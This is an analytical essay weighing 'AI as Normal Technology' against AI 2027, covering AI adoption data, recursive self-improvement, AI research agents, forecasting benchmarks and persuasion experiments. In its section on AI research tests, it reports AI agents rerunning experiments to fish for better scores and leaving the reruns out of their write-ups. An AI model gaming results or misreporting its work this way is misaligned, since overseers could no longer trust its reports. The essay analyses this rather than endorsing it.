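Estimates of how many workplaces use AI depend heavily on the question. At the end of 2025, surveys in the United States gave these results:

| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms using AI in at least one part of the business | 18% |
| The same, with firms weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |

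The weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey. TechInformed reports the other three from a Federal Reserve staff note. The 32% and the 78% both estimate the share of the workforce at firms that use AI, yet the second is more than twice the first. The Federal Reserve staff attribute such gaps to the wording of the questions, how much use counts as adoption and what the person answering knows. For example, a manager may not know that staff are using ChatGPT. Anyone who wants to call adoption fast or slow can find a figure to support it, which is partly why the argument has lasted so long.

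In the Census data, 57% of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Adoption is much higher among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, where 50% to 60% use it.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they regularly did and which of those they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". The St. Louis Fed's 2026 summary of the research, which has the same title, reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of workers using AI for a task they do reaches half in less than 3% of tasks.

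AI use across occupations partly fits both sides' accounts. Clerical workers use AI less than their tasks would suggest, and Bick and his co-authors think that privacy and compliance rules may hold them back. Use is also low in some work involving care or safety, where liability may discourage it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe obstacles of this kind. But workers with a lot of autonomy use AI more than the economists' measures of exposure predict, much like the doctors who used it without asking their hospitals.

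*Has AI Use Reached an Inflection Point, or Not?* (2026) reports a Gallup survey that found less frequent use. At the end of 2025, 12% of American employees used AI every day, up from 10% the previous quarter, and 49% never used it in their jobs.

*NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) summarises a survey of executives in four countries. Around 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

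This is consistent with workers' reports of saving time, because a saving of 2.2% of work hours is small enough for an executive to miss, and workers may spend the time they save on other things. Under the essay's assumption of a 25% gain per assisted hour, the productivity gain would now be about 1.6%, well above the essay's range for 2024 but still modest, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The gain would also be modest if AI were at an early stage of much faster growth, so the productivity data can't yet distinguish between the two forecasts.

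### The argument about key actors

The AI 2027 team also argues that most of these statistics are less relevant to its scenario, in which only the AI companies, the government and the military need to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and already use it to speed up their research. Politicians and their staff matter because AI could help them change the rules that slow everyone else down. The team acknowledges that AI faces more obstacles in industry, especially where firms need robots or have to refit factories.

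Kokotajlo made a similar case when he debated Narayanan on Bankless' podcast *AI DEBATE* (2025), released in June, before the team's written reply. He agreed that AI was changing the economy slowly and said this was about the pace he had predicted. In AI 2027, the economy looks much the same in 2027 as in 2025 and is transformed in 2028, after superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought fully automating the economy would then take about a year instead of 20. He based this on how quickly the United States converted its factories in the Second World War, and assumed that superintelligent AIs could convert factories three to five times faster.

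If the economy looks ordinary in 2027 under both forecasts, low AI use in 2026 doesn't favor "AI as Normal Technology" over AI 2027. The figures for doctors and lawyers provide little support for AI 2027 either. A better test would be how the three key groups use AI, but there is little evidence on two of them.

For government, the team cites a survey in which 51% of employees used AI daily or several times a week. This is more informative than the figures for doctors and lawyers because it measures frequency, but it covers government employees in general and doesn't show what they used AI for. For the military, the team cites $800 million in contracts that the Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025. AI 2027 had predicted this for late 2026. But the total is a maximum, since each of the four contracts was worth up to $200 million, and signing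 a contract is closer to deployment than to diffusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor never address the three groups directly in their guide. Narayanan came closest to an answer in the podcast, when he said that what OpenAI does doesn't matter that much, because hospitals, banks and law firms decide how much power to give to AI, and they face legal penalties if they are careless. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information, the airline had to cover his losses. Kokotajlo agreed that firms are cautious now but expected competition with China to override that caution once superintelligence exists.

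Narayanan also made an exception for AI research, which he called "a purely computational problem". That exception covers the group that matters most to AI 2027. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), he said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. So both sides accept that AI companies could adopt AI quickly for their own research, but they disagree about whether the results could overcome the obstacles outside those companies.

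On government, he expected AI companies to lobby for a wartime partnership with the state, but thought public opposition could stop them. Kokotajlo thought the opponents would lose, because the president would say that China was deploying its own AIs everywhere. Both sides cite past technology. The guide mentions that American air traffic control still runs on equipment from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks. The AI 2027 team accepts that some government archives have resisted computers, but says this matters less than the top politicians who won elections by being good at Twitter.

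"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI because its capabilities are classified and it would need a separate analysis. The AI Futures Project objected that nobody can dismiss the danger of an arms race while leaving out the military, especially when the American armed forces depend on AI from civilian companies. The September guide does not discuss military AI.

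## Whether self-improving AI would escape outside limits

In AI 2027, automated research produces AIs capable enough to remove the obstacles that slow everyone else down. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of those obstacles would remain because they have little to do with how well the AI is designed.

### The argument for speed limits

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor start with a trend that seems to favour the other side. Building an AI application used to take a lot of specialised work, and for some tasks it now takes very little. Language models have made it easy to build a translation tool, and AlphaZero can learn chess from little more than the rules and enough computing power. If the work kept shrinking, eventually nobody would need to build applications at all.

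"AI as Normal Technology" argues that self-improving AI would escape outside limits only where it can practise with little expense or risk, as AlphaZero did by playing games against itself. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop because mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers had to expand testing gradually, using the data from each round of driving to improve the cars before the next.

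AI also faces limits on gaining new knowledge. It can read what people have written, but learning whether a drug works or what an economic policy does usually requires trying it on people or organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. This limit therefore depends partly on societies continuing to restrict them.

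AI research may have a limit of its own. The number of papers on AI has been doubling in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to measure progress by how often new central ideas replace old ones. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer has now dominated for most of a decade despite well-known weaknesses. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. If that holds for AI research, AIs that write thousands of extra papers could make the problem worse, though Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they might instead help solve it.

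### Data efficiency and the teenage driver

In a reply that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as Alexander's work, the AI Futures Project answers the self-driving example by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It argues that driving itself therefore doesn't require two decades, and that AI probably takes so long because of poor data efficiency, meaning that it learns too little from each example.

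Alexander therefore thinks the whole argument about decade-long loops rests on the assumption that AIs will never learn from data more efficiently than they do now, or at least never more efficiently than people. He sees no reason to believe this. He would forecast data efficiency as a variable that rises as AIs get more computing power and better algorithms and start contributing to their own development. He reasons the same way about social knowledge, arguing that some people have advanced social science mostly by reading history and talking to others, with few formal experiments, and that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from.

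A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles agreed with most of the reply but objected to the driving example. To turn right, a rider has to point the handlebars slightly left. Instructors don't teach this. They tell students to look where they want to go, and the students do it without realizing, often disbelieving it when told. It is hard to call this efficient learning from examples, since the students had none. The reader suspects that people inherit the necessary circuits, perhaps from standing upright or chasing prey, and that learning to ride mostly means connecting those circuits to new controls. Much of the training would then have happened through evolution, and nobody can simply program the result into an AI.

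The reader conceded that students might have learned something from watching other riders. Teenagers also have more than 15 years of practice at judging distances and guessing what other people are about to do, so "twenty hours" leaves out most of their learning. But developers can also give an AI broad earlier training, for example on video, and reuse it for every later skill. Teenagers' earlier practice makes them weaker evidence of how little data a learner needs, but it doesn't show that the next skill will take AI another two decades.

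The analogy also leaves out the cost of errors, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the delay. Societies let teenagers drive after a short test because they have long experience of human drivers and tolerate a certain number of crashes. A company with a new kind of driver has no such record. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the American rate. The chance that an equally dangerous fleet would drive N miles without a death is:

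e^(−N / 100 million)

If a car is only as safe as human drivers, its chance of causing no deaths falls below 5% only after about 300 million miles. A car that learned to drive in 20 hours would still need to cover that distance to show, from deaths alone, that it was safer than people. Simulations and data on minor crashes could reduce the distance. Still, data efficiency mainly helps a system learn, and does less to show that the system is safe.

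Current AIs do seem bad at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a benchmark in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and reported little evidence that they learn from their mistakes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues reported that leading models failed to improve over 30 attempts, even with a place to write down lessons. These results support Alexander's diagnosis of why AI is slow to learn, but they can't settle whether the weakness will go away, as he forecasts.

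### Why each side thinks the other missed the point

Alexander calls recursive self-improvement the "key point of disagreement". His team expects it to begin within two to ten years and eventually produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do no longer matter. He was surprised that "AI as Normal Technology" treats it as a minor issue.

The essay predicts that the automation of AI development will increase gradually, with no "singular, discontinuous moment" when self-improvement arrives. Alexander replies that his team's model has no discontinuities either. He compares exponential curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still very steep. In AI 2027, the R&D progress multiplier climbs from 1.5 to about 50 in under two years without any jumps. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how gradual they expect the increase to be, so their prediction does not contradict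 AI 2027.

Alexander is less fair to the argument about crowded research fields. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that AI research may already be resistant to new ideas. Alexander takes them to mean that it might one day become so, and agrees that this is a risk, as it is in any field.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they respond that the disagreement he considers central is not the central one for them. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because they think the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the system and can't be removed by a better technical design. An AI that rewrites its own code would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, and would still need legal permission to treat patients. They admit they "could have been much more explicit" about this in the original essay.

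Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. This is hard to reconcile with their advice, in the same guide, that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make readers more sceptical of their views. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks the thesis has a 5% chance of being wrong without self-improvement and a 30% chance with it. (Narayanan and Kapoor give no numbers.) If a breakthrough raises the reader's probability of self-improvement from 10% to 50%, the overall chance that the thesis is wrong rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. Many breakthroughs would have no such effect, but one that made AI much better at AI research should.

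Their answer also leaves open whether an AI could change the limits themselves. Alexander agrees that outside limits exist, but he expects superintelligent AIs to loosen them, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Redesigning an AI doesn't repeal a regulation, but it might produce an AI that can persuade regulators to repeal it. Whether the limits hold then depends on how much better than people an AI can become at skills like persuasion, which the two teams also dispute.

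### Tests of AI as a researcher

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, though they don't consider this claim essential to their case. In 2026, researchers tested it by giving AI agents whole research projects.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) described a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new way of training a model after its initial training on text. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips (GPUs) and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and beat a strong existing baseline. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the SDPO paper.

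By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and for equal running time it achieved 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually give them a good score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. If people have to check everything an AI researcher reports, using one saves them less time.

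Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but neither matched its results. Astra got the highest score with a partial, unacknowledged rebuild of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but stopped after several bad experiments. Implementing the idea was therefore difficult too, not just coming up with it.

Kirgis and colleagues chose research questions whose answers have no simple score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data have changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each, with $3,000 of credit for running the model, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference, giving them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

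The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. This surprised the team's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors. The agents' research judgement was much worse. They started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too early. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Neither agent started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half their credit unspent.

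The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, except that Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days.

The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote the study. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence, and it released its reviews and other records so that readers could check its interpretation. Owen and Bye's test is useful because it used numerical scores and supported the same conclusion. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so they didn't use it for their main experiments. The restriction may also have lowered the model's result in Epoch AI's test.

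Some evidence also supports the argument about established ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models try to speed up the training of a small model, again without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the most effective changes all resembled published ones.

All of these tests evaluate AI working alone. The loop in AI 2027 begins earlier, when AI makes human researchers faster, and AI may only need to be good at engineering to do that. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that speeding up AI development might not require open-ended research skill.

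### Evidence that AI research is accelerating

By mid-2026 AI companies were describing a lot of partial automation. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not happened. But it said people now made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the work's direction.

METR then investigated Anthropic from the inside. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain this, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending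 on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

These figures can be roughly compared with AI 2027. In the original timelines model, the overall pace is the average of the R&D progress multiplier and 1, so a doubled pace corresponds to a multiplier of 3, the scenario's figure for January 2027. METR's central estimate is therefore close to AI 2027's schedule, but it is far too uncertain to confirm that schedule. METR's full range corresponds to multipliers from 1.2 to 4.8, and some of the acceleration had causes other than AI.

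In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling in pace that is plausibly due to AI. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Whether the speedup compounds is a separate question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided it into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thought METR's findings greatly strengthened the case for the first step. They were weaker evidence that labour alone can keep increasing the total effort, because researchers also need chips for experiments. A twofold speedup without a serious shortage of chips rules out the most pessimistic views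 about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. Davidson therefore shifted his expectations strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion in capabilities afterwards.

OpenAI added another kind of evidence on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published measurements of how well successive OpenAI models predict text after their first stage of training, called pretraining. If p is the probability that a model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next, then:

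Loss = the average of −ln p

Perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's measurements of loss on some of its own code that it had set aside for testing. They left out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further drop in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing power.

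This is evidence that progress in AI methods can speed up sharply, but it doesn't show that AI was responsible. A commenter, gw (2026), proposed a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and solved the problem in early 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power it couldn't exploit before. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default.

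The data fit this account reasonably well. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the later fall looks partly like catching up. He also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend might be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted this.

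Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The sevenfold figure therefore does not show a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.

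### Why faster research would not be enough

METR's findings make it harder to maintain that AI is nowhere close to speeding up its own development. The claim about outside limits is different, because it concerns what happens after the research. Suppose a new medical treatment takes R years to invent and E years to test, approve and bring into ordinary use. If AI makes the research s times faster, the total time is:

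T = R/s + E

If a treatment needs two years of research and eight years of everything else, making research 50 times faster cuts the total from 10 years to 8.04, and no further speedup in research could bring it below eight. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept every measurement of faster AI research and still expect the treatment to arrive at about the usual time.

The AI 2027 forecasters would object to treating E as fixed. If superintelligent AIs could also make testing, approval and adoption four times faster, the treatment would take just over two years. They might design trials that need fewer patients, or persuade a government to change its rules. Evidence that this could work would be an AI system making some slow outside process much faster, without people giving up checks they still wanted. Loss curves and research benchmarks don't measure this. AI 2027 places most of the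 speedup in outside processes after superintelligence arrives, so the forecasters would not expect to see much of it yet.

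## Whether AI can far outperform people at forecasting and persuasion

To loosen the limits outside the laboratory, a superintelligent AI would have to be much better than people at skills such as predicting how a policy will turn out and persuading officials to change it. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

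"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with trained people, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. An AI that clearly beat one trained forecaster would be evidence against the paper's prediction, but clearly beating a good team would be much stronger evidence.

### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor base the prediction on irreducible error, the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict, however skilled. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows how this works. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event took place and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has probability q given everything that anyone could find out in advance. A forecaster who says p can then expect a score of:

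(p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

Skill can remove the error that comes from misjudging the probability, but not the error that comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. If the best possible forecast gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 60% can expect a Brier score of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21 (lower is better). Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already about this close to the limit in geopolitics, so even a far more capable AI could do only slightly better.

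*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that forecasting doesn't reward computation the way chess does. In chess, the rules leave nothing to chance, and a program that examines more positions gets a decisive advantage. The paper says that training and better data can improve forecasting a great deal, but the calculations are fairly simple, so a trained team with ordinary software can achieve almost all of the possible improvement.

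### Alexander's objection and the reply about biology

In the AI Futures Project's reply, Alexander agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. He doubts that there is a single human level, since the best person in a city usually outperforms the best person in a village, and better methods outperform both.

Alexander's main evidence is the recent history of forecasting. He argues that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting accuracy at the level of professional pundits. The political scientist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasters' accuracy in about 1985 and identified a small group, now called superforecasters, who beat the previous best. By about 2015 the forecasting website Metaculus had found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Alexander thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit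 at single superforecasters in 2010 and at teams without software in 2020, and have now simply put it at the current record. He concedes that they chose their example well and that forecasting may not have much room left to improve.

Alexander also argues that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for accurate forecasting, so it would be odd if they were already as good at it as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he treats their claim about people with tools as a claim about biology. They asked whether he thought they meant that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. In their view, people's abilities come from tools and training, which keep improving. Irreducible error isn't fixed either, because better polling, for example, makes elections easier to predict.

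Their reply answers the argument about evolution but not the argument from history, which is about methods and doesn't depend on biology. Tetlock found people who forecast better than the pundits, so some of the pundits' error was reducible, even if nobody could have shown that at the time. Still, past improvement doesn't guarantee more, since each gain leaves less error to remove.

The two sides therefore have a factual disagreement about how far the best teams' forecasts are from the best possible with the same information. Whether anyone can test this depends on what counts as a tool. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor count a person using an AI as the human side, so every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in people. A team that may consult any AI can copy its forecast and do equally well. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could then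 fail only if people made the AI's forecasts worse by overruling them.

The essay compares this with chess. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

The original wording mostly avoids the problem by giving the human team only "simple automated tools". A system that searches hundreds of sources and combines several language models is hardly a simple tool, so a team without one could lose to it. But the guide also counts AI among the tools that make people more capable, which makes the prediction harder to refute.

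Forecasters have already blurred the line between human and AI forecasting. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites a study of 991 people whose forecasts became 24% to 28% more accurate with an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo.

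### AI against superforecasters

Some of the first claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from tests on questions whose answers were already known. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. Its Brier score was 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast. Such tests are unreliable if the AI's searches return pages written after the event, and the system's developers found such leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested the system on 64 questions about future events, but they compared it with market prices instead of superforecasters, and the sample was too small to show which was more accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* considers this the most careful of the early studies but doesn't accept it as proof that AI had matched superforecasters.

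ForecastBench also scores AIs on events that haven't happened yet. Half its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of whether the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap as large as the one observed would be quite likely even if they were equally accurate. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median, which no AI had done before.

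The data on human forecasters in this comparison is limited and old. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced it to 39 superforecasters who each made one round of forecasts on 21 July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's. Cassi's was 0.022 better on a different set of questions, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

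The superforecasters and the AIs on the main leaderboard could also start from a market price. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. None were demonstrably better after correction for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's and the superforecasters' came closest. An AI that matches superforecasters on these questions is therefore improving only slightly on the market price.

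Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection matters because the prediction is mainly about teams. One advantage of the old baseline for testing the prediction is that forecasters in July 2024 had much weaker AI tools than they have now. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

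Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's briefly fell below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a forecaster who says 100% gets the worst possible score when wrong, so one success doesn't show that their confidence was justified.

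### Teams of bots against teams of people

Metaculus has run a closer test of the prediction, because a team of people and a team of bots forecast the same future events. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring 2026. Ten of the site's professional forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't influence the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

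The latest results, from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, show almost no difference between the teams. A score of zero in this table means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
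| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots showed no clear progress for four seasons, then nearly closed the gap in the next. The same method of combining forecasts that had helped people also helped the bots. According to Metaculus, the best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team, well below the ten-bot team. Adding many weaker bots made the team worse.

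People do better when forecasters are compared individually. Nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with about 50 questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer cup, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. Luck also matters a lot with so few questions.

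The team tests don't exactly match the prediction either. Their questions range from elections to Tesla's deliveries. In spring, the bots beat the Pros on numerical questions but lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small. The Pros could also use AI, which makes them a stronger opponent than a team with simple tools. But the median of ten people's forecasts may be less accurate than a forecast the same ten people would make together after arguing about the evidence.

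In these results, AI has caught up with trained forecasters but has not clearly passed them. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is also what we would see if AI were about to pass the forecasters. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, called the prediction a "great test case" in July and admitted that he had never found a decisive refutation. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

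### How much better forecasts could get

In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander sees roughly a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters instead of levelling off near them. He is responding to Daniel Reeves, who thinks people may already be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Reeves co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets' errors were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sport and 6% smaller for film takings.

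Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, the markets' Brier scores were 0.04 better than always guessing 50%. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, the professionals beat a comparable baseline by 0.13. This shows that geopolitics is more predictable than sport, but not how much of the remaining error anyone could remove.

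He guesses at that using a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the best team perhaps 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. If AI improves on the best people by as much as markets improved on statistical models, it will reach 56. If the gap is more like the one between people and the best chess programs, it will reach 85. He then imagines a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. On average, an AI scoring 56 would move the market's forecast to 54%, and one scoring 85 would move it to 62%.

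These are very rough guesses, but they show why it matters that Narayanan and Kapoor give no threshold for "meaningfully". An improvement from 50% to 54% could earn a lot of money for a trader who made thousands of bets, but it would hardly help a government that had to make one decision.

Forecasts of AI progress provide some evidence that trained people aren't always near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by the end of the year. One surprise is weak evidence, but an error in the same direction every year isn't irreducible, because forecasters could learn to correct it. Some experts dispute that there is any such pattern, and evidence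 from forecasts of AI progress may not apply to forecasts of elections.

Alexander now says that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. The experts he consulted still thought it was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions matter more to someone choosing a policy, but the team tests and leaderboards mostly measure performance on ordinary ones.

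### Persuasion

Much of the evidence on persuasion is about changing people's opinions, which is easier than getting them to act against their interests. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 participants debated social and political questions online against either a person or GPT-4 and rated their agreement before and after. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed. The human debaters had no special training, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds.

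A quiz experiment led by Philipp Schoenegger in the same year tested something closer to the prediction. Participants earned money for correct answers while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude succeeded more often than the human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, and the participants it misled earned less. In a narrow sense, an AI was better than people at getting others to act against their interests. But the participants were mistaken about a fact and had only a small bonus at stake. Talking someone into giving up their savings or betraying an employer is much harder, and the right human comparison would be an experienced fraudster or recruiter.

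*AI is not normal technology* also points to suicides after long conversations with chatbots, and to a chatbot that may have encouraged a man to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases involve grave harm, but they don't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a person could have had the same influence. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, note in their guide that widely predicted AI manipulation of elections has not materialised. This is weak evidence about what AI could do, because few people may have seriously tried. The prediction about persuasion still has to be tested against trained persuaders, on a decision where people stand to lose something.

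## Probabilities, speculative risks and the burden of proof

Metaculus can score people and bots on geopolitical questions because the outcomes are soon known, but no tournament can similarly score the claim that AI will kill everyone. The two sides disagree about whether governments should use probabilities for such an event, and about how much justification a government needs before it restricts AI to prevent one.

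### What makes a risk speculative

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected the limits of the astronomers' measurements, and better measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with an analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade. Most of that uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and further observations probably won't remove it. They therefore don't count nuclear war as speculative.

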